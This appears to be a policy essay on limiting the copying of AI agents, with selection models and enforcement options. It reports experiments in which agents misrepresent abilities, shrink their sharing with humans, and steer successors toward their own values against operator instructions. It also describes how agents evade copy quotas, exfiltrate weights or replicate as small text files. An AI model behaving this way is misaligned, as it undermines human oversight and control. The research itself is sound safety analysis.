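Digital minds would face strong selection because they are cheap to copy and would compete for low wages. Hanson thinks this could restart healthy cultural evolution if they are allowed to develop their cultures independently of ours. He admits this and every other remedy he considers might fail. The alternatives are mostly worse, since they include bringing back poverty, war and disease.

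### Whether weaker selection must lead to decline

A simple model helps to test the argument. Take the gap between a culture's norms and those that would suit its circumstances best. In each generation, chance moves the norms one step in either direction, and some process of correction closes a share k of the gap. In the long run the average squared gap settles at

1 / (1 − (1 − k)²)

The typical gap is 2.3 steps if correction closes 10% of the gap per generation, and 7.1 steps if it closes only 1%. The culture is worse adapted in the second case, but it doesn't keep getting worse. The gap grows without limit only when correction stops altogether, reaching about 10 steps after 100 generations and 20 after 400.

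Weak correction leaves a culture much further behind when its surroundings change rapidly. If the best norms move half a step per generation in a constant direction, and correction closes a fraction k of the gap each generation, the culture trails them by 0.5 / k steps on average. That is 5 steps when k is 10% and 50 when k is 1%. So Hanson is right to worry about slow correction and fast change together, but weaker selection by itself doesn't imply endless decline.

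Selection also needn't be the only way to correct bad practices. Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that cultural selection isn't necessary to explain how cultures become well adapted. People can notice that a practice is failing and change it without waiting for a rival culture to replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes social learning as an important agent of adaptation even in animals. Hanson could accept this for tools and business methods but deny it for norms that nobody can change alone. Governments that have tried to raise birth rates have had little lasting success, which gives him some support but is far from showing that deliberate correction of norms can't work.

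In a comment on another of Hanson's essays, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, a reader asks whether cultural drift might be good. Someone in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting, and few people now wish that their culture had stayed as it was. Hanson generally answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to last. That's true, but a culture only has to be adaptive enough to last, which may leave room for much that doesn't help anyone reproduce. Hanson replies that nobody knows how to stay only slightly maladaptive.

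Even if Hanson is right about cultural drift, unrestricted copying is an odd way to address it. Selection among digital minds would favour norms that suit minds in data centres. It wouldn't raise human birth rates or simplify human law. Copying would save our culture only if digital minds are our descendants in the way he claims, and strong selection makes that less likely.

### Reproductive liberty

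Opponents of limits can also appeal to liberty. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to marry and found a family. People who defend reproductive freedom usually want to protect several interests, including control over one's body, family life and the freedom to shape one's own future. Not all of these interests apply to an agent that copies itself.

Of the interests that reproductive freedom protects in humans, control over one's body applies least to AI agents. Governments have limited human births through forced sterilisation and abortion, and those abuses are a large part of why reproductive freedom needs protection. A data centre can stop an agent from copying itself simply by refusing it more hardware. But the interest does apply if officials enforce the limit by editing the agent's goals, because they would be altering its mind without its permission.

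A company can't claim a right to reproduce on the grounds of family life, and an agent that copies itself has only a weak claim, since it has no child to raise. But a brain emulation with ordinary human desires could want a child as much as anyone does. A quota of one or two children would protect most of what it cares about.

Of the reasons for protecting human reproduction, the freedom to shape one's future applies best to AI agents. An agent might want a copy so that it can pursue two projects at once, and it might need one to survive. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival. Such a move involves copying the mind and then deleting the original, so a ban that treated every copy as reproduction would trap minds on failing machines. Legislators could avoid this by counting only the instances that run at the same time,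 which would leave agents free to move and to keep inactive backups.

Reproductive liberty would also include a right not to be copied, which would prevent a lot of copying. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying, along with imprisonment and murder, among the abuses someone could inflict on a digital mind inside a private computer. If agents had this right, a company with a large order to fill would need a worker's consent before starting ten thousand copies of it.

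A right to reproduce probably doesn't include a right to unlimited copies. In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran declared that parents may decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have, which implies that other people's interests count. Bostrom and Shulman compare reproduction by AIs to spending on elections, where the law may restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech because they have so much more capacity to use it. An agent that wants a companion needs only one copy. Even the thousandth copy would be useful to an agent that wants influence, but nobody has an unlimited right to influence over others.

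The right to reproduce therefore counts heavily against a total ban on copying by minds that want to copy themselves, but only slightly against a generous quota. The right may also count against creating such minds. Bradley and Saad give several reasons why a company may have no right to create Emma, including that someone would have to restrict her procreative freedom to keep humanity safe. A developer who gives a mind a strong wish to multiply, knowing that the law will have to frustrate that wish, harms that mind.

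### Minds with no wish to copy themselves

Developers could avoid that harm by making minds that don't want to multiply. Schwitzgebel's argument about competing lineages suggests that this wouldn't work for long unless every developer did it. The approach is also open to the moral objection that the designer is manufacturing consent to a restriction.

Bradley and Saad discuss two thought experiments about similar designs. Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to any specification. He thinks it would be permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that longs to plunge into the Sun, and knows and approves of how its makers designed it. They argue that making such a mind for a trivial mission would be wrong, because the mind would lack self-respect.

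Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between designing a digital mind's wishes and genetically engineering a child's. A child has natural dispositions that parents can leave alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some motivations, so they may as well choose ones with good results. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the implanted ones, a problem a digital mind could perhaps avoid.

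Bradley and Saad doubt that real developers could create Emma so directly. Developers can't write her values into her at the start, so they have to train her, test her for unwanted wishes and remove them, possibly when she is already conscious. Her consent can't justify this process, because the process produces that consent. Informed consent also requires that she know the truth, but the tests depend on deceiving her. Since training keeps altering her mind, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she still agrees at the next.

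These objections are serious when a mind's existing wish to copy itself is removed, but much weaker when a mind is created without that wish. An employer who relies on a compliant worker's consent is using it to excuse a miserable life. A contented mind with no interest in copying itself has no comparable misery to excuse, much as most people don't want a thousand children and are no worse off for it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving AIs particular motivations isn't generally wrong, although some ways of doing it may be.

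They also mention a safeguard for training: a developer could save a mind before changing its motivations, then let the saved version see the results and approve or veto them. This would give the earlier mind a say, as long as the developer accepted a veto. It wouldn't settle the matter completely, since earlier training would already have shaped the saved version.

Bradley and Saad think a mind should be able to reflect on its values and perhaps change them. If developers allow that, some minds will probably acquire a wish to multiply, even if they were successfully designed without one. Good design could make a limit on copying less burdensome, but the limit would still frustrate those minds.

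### Lives that a cap would prevent

If digital minds would have good lives, a cap on copying them prevents a great deal of good. How much this matters depends on one's view of population ethics, the study of whom we should bring into existence. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, so every good life that a cap prevents is a loss. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people who value creating good lives would regard failing to create vast numbers of happy digital minds as an existential catastrophe.

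But each life may get worse as the population grows, because more minds share the same wealth. Suppose a cap would hold the population at 10 million minds, each with a welfare of 50, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad. Total welfare is then 500 million. Without the cap, there would be a billion minds.

| Welfare per mind without a cap | Total without a cap | Total view | Asymmetric view |
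|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1,000 million | Against the cap | No objection to the cap |
| +0.2 | 200 million | For the cap | No objection to the cap |
| −0.1 | −100 million | For the cap | Strongly for the cap |

The total view therefore doesn't automatically favour free copying. It does favour it in the first row, but only by preferring a billion lives barely worth living to 10 million excellent ones. Derek Parfit called an extreme version of this result the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers regard it as a reason to reject the total view.

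On the asymmetric view, the fact that a life would be miserable counts against creating it, but the fact that it would be happy doesn't count in favour. A cap that prevents only good lives then needs no special justification, and one that prevents miserable lives is very valuable. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a variant on which people have a duty to keep the future's total welfare above zero. Someone who holds this variant might oppose a cap if many suffering minds already existed and only happy ones could offset them.

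Person-affecting views hold that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." A copy that never exists can't be worse off, so a cap wrongs no one by preventing it, and existing people may support a cap to protect their own interests. But a strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who aren't yet born, and that the misery of future digital minds is irrelevant to the decision to create them. Most people who like the slogan will want a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everybody else. On that version, supporters of a cap still have to justify preventing good lives.

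The total view gives less reason to oppose temporary caps than it first appears. As Bostrom and Shulman observe, on total views it doesn't matter when or where a good life happens. If a 50-year cap made a billion-year future begin 50 years late, it would reduce the total value by one part in 20 million, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by more than that. This argument doesn't extend to permanent caps, and restrictions meant to be temporary tend to last.

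A limit on the number of minds may also prevent less welfare than it seems to, because the permitted minds could run faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, and cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take roughly double the hardware over a wide range of speeds. Ten million minds at a hundred times normal speed would then need about as much hardware as a billion at normal speed, and would live through as many subjective years. Speeding up minds should also appeal to people with person-affecting views, because the extra years go to minds that already exist. A cap on total computing power could not be avoided this way.

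Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that doesn't cap the number of digital minds. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%, then on the total view the outcome would be 99.99% as good as the best possible. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as owning everything, given the enormous wealth that digital minds could produce. Protecting a share for humans would therefore address much of the worry about overcrowding, but it would be hard to protect that share forever from a much larger and more capable population.

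### Facts that would move each side

The case against limits depends heavily on digital minds being conscious, or mattering morally for some other reason. If none do, nobody is enslaved, no one's liberty is at stake and a cap prevents no good lives. Hanson could still argue from cultural drift, though few people would accept unconscious software as their descendants. Opponents don't need to be certain that digital minds matter, however. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation like Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They argue that even a 1% chance of her having interests comparable to a human's would mean that the company's treatment of her needs a justification. The evidence is weaker for systems that don't resemble brains.

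Whether digital minds want to reproduce matters almost as much. If they don't, a limit frustrates nobody, and the argument from liberty doesn't apply. If they do, both sides have a stronger case, because a mind that badly wants to multiply has more to lose from a limit and is also more likely to spread at other minds' expense. Researchers won't learn much by asking agents that developers have trained to give a particular answer, so they would have to look for the wish before training could remove it.

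The case against limits also depends on how good life would be in an unrestricted population. Hanson expects wages near subsistence. For humans, such wages have usually meant hunger and disease, but a digital mind at subsistence would have all the power and hardware it needs, so it might be poor but comfortable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could make it happy. In a freely evolving population, however, minds would come to have whatever feelings helped their lineages grow, whether or not those feelings were pleasant.

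Shulman and Bostrom's explanation of human suffering suggests that selection could give digital minds intense pleasures and only mild pains. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A digital worker, by contrast, might gain ten thousand copies from one successful afternoon and lose only a single instance from a bad one. This is speculative, and a lineage down to its last copy would be in much the same position as the animal in the fire. If it is right, though, supporters of the total view would have a strong reason to oppose a permanent cap.

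## Whether limits on copying would stop selection

Some limits on copying would keep a population's values roughly where they are, but others would not. Many proposals assume that it is enough for agents to make fewer copies, or for every type to make copies at the same rate. Values can also shift without extra copies, and a limit on copying would do little about those shifts.

### Two types over many periods

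Take 1,000 agents, of which 990 belong to type A and 10 to type B. Each period the number of As grows by 2% and the number of Bs by 10%. The ratio of Bs to As then rises by the same factor every period, a standard result that Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies to AI agents:

ratio after t periods = starting ratio × (1.10 / 1.02)^t

The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 61 periods. By then there are about 6,700 agents, and half of them are Bs.

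Now suppose a regulator caps the population at 1,000 and agents go on competing for places. If operators remove the same proportion of As and Bs each period to get back under the cap, the removals don't change the ratio of As to Bs, and B still reaches half the population after 61 periods. Harris notes the same about the standard biological model, where a shortage of resources can change the size of a population without affecting each type's share. The cap leaves 500 Bs running instead of about 3,350, which could prevent a lot of harm if every B is dangerous, but the population's average values end up the same as they would without the cap.

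A cap would slow selection if it also slowed turnover. If the population is full and nobody ever switches an agent off, no new copy can start, so each variant's share of the population stays the same. This is unlikely to last, because operators constantly replace old versions, and variants can compete for each place that opens.

A quota on growth does change the ratio, as long as it is tight enough.

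| Rule | Growth of A | Growth of B | Periods until B reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2% | 10% | 61 |
| No type may grow by more than 5% | 2% | 5% | 159 |
| No type may grow by more than 2% | 2% | 2% | Never |
| The 2% quota, partly evaded by B | 2% | 2.8% | 588 |

The 5% quota restrains only B, but B still outgrows A. Only a quota that holds B to A's growth rate stops B from spreading. In the last row, B evades that quota enough to keep a tenth of its original advantage, and it still eventually makes up half the population. This takes 49 years if a period is a month, which may be long enough for people to notice and respond. If a period is a day, it takes about 19 months.

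The last row is also too optimistic if agents differ in how well they evade. Suppose that one agent in a million can keep half of B's advantage and so grows by 6% a period. Its type would make up half the population after about 360 periods, long before less skilled evaders would reach that share. Under a quota, selection favours the ability to evade quotas instead of whatever made B popular. Cadotte shows more generally that selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorised copying above a set limit even if no agent's own rate changes.

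### Experiments with a fixed number of agents

Two experiments with language-model agents kept the population size fixed, so they show what happens under a cap. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a simulated market with at most twenty agents, and selection was still fast. After 25 rounds, the leading lineage made up on average 93% of the agents in the version that charged for text and 47% in the version that fined mistakes.

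In the version of the market without prices, Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, which works like a cap with a lottery for places. The leading lineage still ended up with 32% of the population, and on average fewer than seven of the twenty founding lineages survived. A lottery removes selection, but in a small population chance alone can make one lineage common, whether its values are good or bad. A regulator who wanted to keep a mixture of values would therefore need a large population as well as a fair lottery.

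In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) tested generosity to humans, a value that people might care about. A language model ran 100 farms, each with a written constitution of up to ten principles. Half grew barley and half grew hops, and a barley farm had to trade with a hops farm before either could brew beer. Each farm then divided its beer between humans and its own expansion. Every round, 40 farms closed. The farms that had invested most in expansion were the most likely to win the vacant places, and the new farms there inherited the winners' constitutions.

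All the farms began with a rule to give humans at least half of their beer, but over 100 rounds humans received 14% of it. The farms' commitments to people weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth, though few farms became openly selfish.

One would expect this decline if a cap doesn't stop selection, but competition may not have caused all of it. The farms also revised their constitutions every round, and each had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch. Chassang didn't run a comparison in which farms won places by lottery, so it's hard to tell how much generosity they would have lost through rewriting alone. Rewriting may also explain why accuracy rose in Pilgrim and colleagues' lottery.

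### How each limit affects selection

A cap on the total number of agents does not change the selection or mutation term of the Price equation unless officials also change how agents win places under the cap. The other limits on copying have a larger effect.

A ban on self-replication reduces the selection term only by the part that comes from copies agents make of themselves, so it has no effect if customers order all the copies. Suppose self-replication accounts for 2 of the 8 percentage points by which B outgrows A, and customers' orders account for the rest. Under the ban, B grows by 8% a period and reaches half after about 80 periods instead of 61.

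Human approval of each copy can affect both terms, because the approver can refuse a popular type or reject a change to its prompt. But to slow B to A's rate, approvers would have to refuse four out of five requests for new Bs while granting every request for As. The refusal rate must be this high because existing Bs keep running, and their owners can ask for more copies next period. Recalling Bs would take less effort. Switching off about 7.3% of all Bs each period would stop their spread, even if approvers granted every request.

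A quota per lineage reduces the selection term, but it can introduce a new bias, because giving every lineage the same number of copies favours small lineages. If lineage A has 990 agents, lineage B has 10, and each may make ten copies a period, then after one period there are 1,000 As and 20 Bs, and B's share has nearly doubled. To keep shares constant, officials would have to allot copies in proportion to each lineage's size, which would also protect lineages that are already large.

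A quota per parent is weaker still. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves agents to write mathematical proofs and has a soft limit of this kind. It chooses parents partly by ability, but divides an agent's chance of being chosen by one plus the number of children it already has, so an agent with nine children has a tenth of its original chance. But its children can become parents immediately, and each starts with no children. If they are as able as their parent, the lineage is about nine times as likely to be chosen as its founder was at the start. The rule therefore spreads reproduction among more parents but doesn't necessarily restrain a successful lineage.

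A deposit changes which traits selection favours. Suppose each agent must pay a $100 deposit to copy itself, and does so as soon as it has saved the money. Type A saves $5 a period and doubles every 20 periods. Type B saves $10 and doubles every 10. If B starts at 1% of the population, it reaches half after about 133 periods. A $200 deposit would double that time, but B would still reach half. B has the same advantage whether it saves more through skill, thrift or fraud. If owners pay instead, the deposit favours agents with rich owners and agents that make their owners rich.

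*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation with a rule much like a deposit, in which agents gathered energy and could reproduce once they had 150 units. Nobody told them to reproduce, but they did, and the population grew exponentially while energy was plentiful. Most agents reproduced at close to the minimum, while others built up larger reserves first. The paper suggests that the agents had an intrinsic drive to reproduce. That seems premature, since a language model in a world that resembles a story about wildlife may just be continuing the story. The simulation does show that an energy requirement for reproduction doesn't restrain agents that can easily meet it.

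An exact-copy rule sets the mutation term to zero at the moment of copying, but exact copies still diverge once they start work. The rule also leaves the selection term unchanged, so if the 10 Bs already exist, they still make up half the population after 61 periods. If there are no Bs yet, the rule may prevent them from ever appearing, so it is most useful before harmful variants exist. Engineers could stop B's spread by retraining about 7.3% of Bs into As each period, but a strict exact-copy rule would forbid this because a retrained agent is a variant.

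These effects last only as long as the limit does. If a quota holds B at 1% for 50 periods and then expires, B takes another 61 periods to reach 50%. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the period after people lose control of AI reproduction. Where alignment with human wishes puts an agent at a disadvantage and no longer helps it reproduce, aligned types lose ground to agents that pursue their own ends. The more AI generations pass in one human generation, the faster this happens. This suggests that people would have to keep rewarding aligned agents, for instance by favouring them when restoring systems after a shock, because earlier control alone won't preserve their values.

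### Wealth, speed and computing power

Influence can shift between groups of AI agents without any change in their numbers, so counting agents can miss it. Suppose two groups of AI investors start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, with one earning 6% a year and the other 4%. The first group will own 90% of the total after about 115 years. At returns of 60% and 40%, it would take about 16 years. This isn't selection in the strict sense, because no agent is copied. But if the groups have different values, agents with the first group's values end up controlling most of the money, just as they would if that group had multiplied.

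A tax that rises steeply with wealth could prevent this, but a flat tax on wealth wouldn't, because it would take the same proportion from both groups, much as a cap removes the same proportion of As and Bs.

A type of agent can also do more work by running faster instead of having more copies. If there are 990 As and ten Bs, and each B runs 99 times as fast as an A, the Bs do as much work as all of the As together. Officials who count instances would put B at 1% of the population, though it produces half of the output. A limit on computing power would cover both speed and numbers, but if agents compete for shares of that power, the more successful type still gains.

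This would still matter once everybody is rich. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel points out that some things stay scarce even with near-magical technology. Only one competitor can come first in a contest, and not everyone can have power over others. Agents that want such things would have a reason to accumulate more than their rivals.

### Successors that differ from their makers

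An operator can replace an agent with one successor and stay within almost any quota. If the successor has different values, the population changes through the mutation term. Suppose A and B have equal quotas, but each period operators replace 5% of As with successors that have B's values. B passes half of the population after 14 periods, more than four times as fast as it did by copying itself rapidly.

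Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems would push successors towards their own values. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models trained to identify with different things, such as their weights, model family or goals. In one scenario, the model decided how much of a successor's training material should come from each self-conception. Depending on the version, the models raised their own group's share to half in 67% to 88% of responses. When a successor could carry on whatever the model identified with, the model made it a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instruction. Models without the special training nearly always left the successor to the operator.

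These were choices in test scenarios, and the strongest results came from models that researchers had trained to have a particular idea of themselves. They still show a way for models to pass on their traits that a quota on copies would not limit. A model that influences the training of one successor can pass on more of its traits than a model with a hundred copies that have no influence on training.

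Agents can also change their own values without leaving a successor. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked from written statements of value, which they could edit in some runs. In a preliminary reading, the edited statements became longer and more specific to the task. Differences in average score between agents with different starting values were about a third as large as when the values stayed fixed. Similar scores don't prove that the agents ended up with similar values, but the task seems to have shaped their values as well as their work.

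A more worrying case comes from an experiment by Ying and colleagues, which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise. Agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own instructions. They began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent changed individually, so a limit on copying wouldn't have affected the result.

### Traits passed on through data, memory and conversation

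Values can also move between lineages. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model with a strong preference, say for owls, writes lists of numbers. Researchers remove anything that isn't a number and train another model on the lists. The second model sometimes acquires the first model's preference.

Early results suggested that subliminal learning works only between models that started from the same weights, which would make it a minor concern for a quota on lineages. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. It counted a run as a clear transfer if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student.

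| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear transfer | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore happens, but it is weak. In some models, the frequency of each number carried much of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the students kept 40% to 92% of the effect in these models and 5% to 36% in another family. An inspector could not spot this signal by reading the data.

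In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. They found that it depends on the size of the adapter added in training, and that it vanishes when training changes all of a model's weights. It also depends on the wording around the task. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in about 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 20% or fewer with other prompts. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so the two teams disagree about that condition. On present evidence, subliminal learning looks like a real but unreliable way for values to spread. They probably spread more strongly through ordinary training data in which a model openly expresses its views.

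The evidence on whether shared memory carries traits between agents is also mixed. *Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether a bias in one agent's stored notes would pass to later agents that consulted them. A bias about answer length spread in older models, mostly through the content of the notes. A bias towards authority did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs.

Conversation alone can change an agent's answers. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play more than 3,500 games in which three players could cooperate or betray one another, and gave the models a personality questionnaire before and after. Llama 3.3's agreeableness score fell by 17 percentage points after games with ordinary opponents, and by 32 when one opponent had instructions to win by any means. But the direction of change depended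 on the model. After games among ordinary players, the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose on four of six cooperative traits and fell on none. Each game began with fresh agents, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes would outlast the conversation, though they could if an agent saved its conclusions to memory.

Chassang compares this kind of spread to that of plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, sometimes across species. Plasmids can spread antibiotic resistance without the resistant strain having to outbreed the others. He sees something similar in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents adopted goals and beliefs from messages that other agents had left on a shared board. There is no sign in the reports he cites that any agent made a full copy of itself.

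Sharing data leads to selection when some agents' data spreads more than others'. If developers train new models mostly on the output of popular agents, those agents in effect have more offspring, even if every agent has the same quota of copies. A regulator could count such training as reproduction. The quota would then apply to datasets and messageboards as well as running agents, and would cover a large part of ordinary software development.

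### Cell division and honeybees

Biology has much longer-running examples of limits on reproduction within a group. An animal's body is a population of cells that could multiply at one another's expense, and it restrains them in several ways. Cadotte draws on the biologist Leo Buss, who described how many animals set aside the cells that can contribute to offspring. A skin cell that multiplies quickly may form a lump, but it normally can't pass its advantage on to the animal's young. Specialised cells also tend to lose the ability to divide, and damaged cells often destroy themselves.

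Many human cells can divide only a limited number of times. The protective ends of their chromosomes shorten with each division, and in the laboratory such cells usually stop after about 50 doublings. Because this limits generations rather than the total number of descendants, one cell could still become about a million billion. A tumour of one cubic centimetre has roughly a billion cells, which takes only 30 doublings. Most cancers also escape the limit by reactivating an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of the chromosomes.

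The body's limits on cell division work well on the whole, and trillions of cells cooperate for decades. But cancer still causes about one death in six worldwide, and treatment can favour the cells that resist it. Cadotte cites Richard Michod and Denis Roze, who describe how cells can evolve ways around a restriction and how organisms can evolve further restrictions in response. This is a reason to use several limits on agents together, and to expect any single quota to weaken over time.

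Limits on AI agents have one advantage over limits on cells. A cell carries its limits in its DNA, where a mutation can disable them, whereas a data centre can keep an agent's quota outside the agent's files, so an error in copying can't remove it. But a tumour usually dies with the body, and the next cancer has to start again, while an agent that finds a way around a quota could pass the method to other agents for years. Natural selection also spent hundreds of millions of years removing animals that controlled their cells badly. Human society can't rely on a similar process, because it has no large population of rival societies in which those with worse rules would fail and the better rules would survive.

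Honeybees show how members of a group can enforce a limit on one another. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which normally become males. Other workers eat most of these eggs and leave the queen's alone. As a result, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

The biologist Francis Ratnieks explained this in the 1980s using the measure of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons. If the queen has mated with ten males who father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is only 0.15. Each worker therefore does best, in evolutionary terms, if she lays eggs and destroys everyone else's. When all the workers do this, hardly any of their eggs survive.

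Even this system sometimes fails. In South Africa, a lineage of Cape honeybee workers has spread through the hives of a neighbouring subspecies since about 1990. These workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females that are nearly exact copies of their mother, and the host workers fail to remove many of the eggs. The invaders do little work, and the host colony eventually collapses.

AI agents wouldn't police one another for the same reason bees do. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so no copy gains by preventing another from reproducing. Agents from a different lineage would gain by policing them, but the benefit would go mainly to their own lineage. People would have to design agents to enforce a limit, and then keep selection from eroding that design.

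Chassang tried this in the farming experiment. Some farms had a rule against trading with partners that didn't promise to share with humans. Others also refused partners that weren't selective about their own trading partners. A third group relaxed its demands when sharing had become rare.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to humans | Beer that went to humans | Successful trades |
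|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that aren't selective | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these demands when sharing is rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Policing helped, but generosity still declined over time in every group. The strictest rules produced hardly more beer for humans than the simpler refusal did, because farms turned away so many partners that total output fell. Chassang's mathematics helps explain the decline in generosity. Strict enforcers can drive out a few selfish newcomers when they make up the whole population, but they keep giving beer away when they are outnumbered, so they recover less easily from a bad run than selfish agents do. If they share half their output in a population of ten, and new types keep appearing at a low rate, they make up only about 0.2% of the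 population in the long run. The flexible rule does better because its followers stop making sacrifices while they are in the minority.

Each farm could also read its partner's constitution before trading, an advantage that real agents may lack. Honeybees rely on a similar ability, since they can usually tell a worker's egg from a queen's.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments compares the main kinds of limit directly. A better one could start from Pilgrim and colleagues' market and give the agents work in which cutting corners pays but rarely shows. Nine in ten agents would begin with honest instructions and one in ten with instructions to cut corners. Researchers would test honesty separately and never use the results to decide which agents to copy. They could then run the same market under several rules:

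- no limit on copying
- a cap on the total, with places won by profit
- a cap with places won by lottery
- an equal growth quota for every lineage
- a deposit that agents pay from their earnings
- exact copies only

Researchers would run each rule twice, once with isolated agents and once with agents that could share notes, keep their profits to buy more computing power and write their successors' instructions. After every round they would calculate both terms of the Price equation for honesty and would also weight each agent by the computing power it controls.

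The populations would have to be much larger than twenty. Chance usually outweighs an advantage that is much smaller than one divided by the number of agents. The evader that keeps a tenth of its advantage gains about 0.8% a period on its rivals, and that gain would be invisible among twenty agents but fairly clear among a thousand. Researchers would also need more than ten runs of each rule, since Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't tell a rise of 29 percentage points in their lottery from chance. They would need several base models too, because Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation rose over the generations among agents built on one model and fell among agents built on another.

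The case for limiting copies would be strong if honesty fell without the equal quota but held steady under it, even when agents could share notes and keep their profits. If honesty fell just as far with the quota as without it, regulators would do better to look at what agents earn, what they share and who designs their successors than to limit copying.

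## Whether limits on copying could be enforced

A limit on copying works only if somebody can detect new copies and stop those that break the rules. How to do this depends on what a copy needs to run. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests for the UK's AI Security Institute, divide self-replication into four tasks: obtaining resources such as money, getting a model's weights out of storage, installing them on another computer, and staying there. A copy that a company orders needs the same money, weights and computer access, but the company provides them. An enforcer could therefore try to control the computers, the weights, or the identities under which agents log in and pay.

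### Licensing and metering computing power

Data centres are the most visible place to enforce limits on copying, because large ones use a lot of electricity and buy specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. A government could require a licence for every data centre above a certain size. To keep the licence, the operator would have to verify its customers, refuse to run agents that lack a permit and admit inspectors.

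Licensing only computing sites above a certain size would limit training better than it would limit copying. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, but a finished model may run on a single server, and a small one on a laptop. A company that wanted to evade a quota could spread its agents over hundreds of sites too small to need a licence. Licensed operators would also struggle to tell what their customers are running, because a cloud company rents machines to thousands of businesses and usually promises not to look at their data.

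Under metering, each chip, or the software that manages it, would record how much computation a customer used. Officials could use these records to enforce a cap on computing power but not a quota on copies, because the same amount of computation can run different numbers of agents. For example, a server that can write 2,000 tokens a second in total could run 20 agents at 100 tokens a second each, or 200 agents at 10, and the meter reading would be the same. Even the cap would loosen over time as software improves. If the computation an agent needs halved every year, the same cap would allow eight times as many agents after three years.

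Companies that sell access to their models already measure each customer's use in order to bill for it, and they commonly limit how many requests a customer may send per minute. A government could base a quota on those records without new technology. The quota would not cover agents whose owners run the models on their own machines.

### Securing the weights

A developer can encrypt a model's weights, give very few employees access to them and limit how fast data can leave the computing cluster. The last measure works because advanced models are large. If a cluster can send out only one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes nearly twelve days, which gives security staff time to notice.

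Officials would also have to identify the models they found. A hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, identifies exact copies reliably. But changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't link a lightly retrained variant to the original. Officials would have to compare the models' weights or behaviour to assign the variant to a lineage, and both comparisons get harder the more the variant has changed.

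Storing a model's weights securely guards against theft and escape, but it doesn't stop the owner from running more copies. A server can load the weights once and use them to run many agents at the same time, so starting another agent may not involve copying the weights. An inspector who counted weight files would have little idea how many agents were running.

Some agents can also spread without copying any model weights. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent only has to copy the text files to replicate. At one megabyte a second, 100 kilobytes of text would leave the cluster in a tenth of a second. These agents are small because they depend on a model that somebody else runs. A commercial provider can stop every copy on an account by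 closing the account, but there may be no such account to close if the agents use an open-weight model on a rented server.

### Registering agents

A registry would give every agent an identifier linked to its owner and its lineage. The agent would prove its identity with a digital signature whenever it opened an account, made a payment or rented a server, and banks and cloud companies would turn away agents that couldn't. Quotas per lineage and deposits both depend on a system like this, because officials have to know which lineage a new copy belongs to and who paid its deposit.

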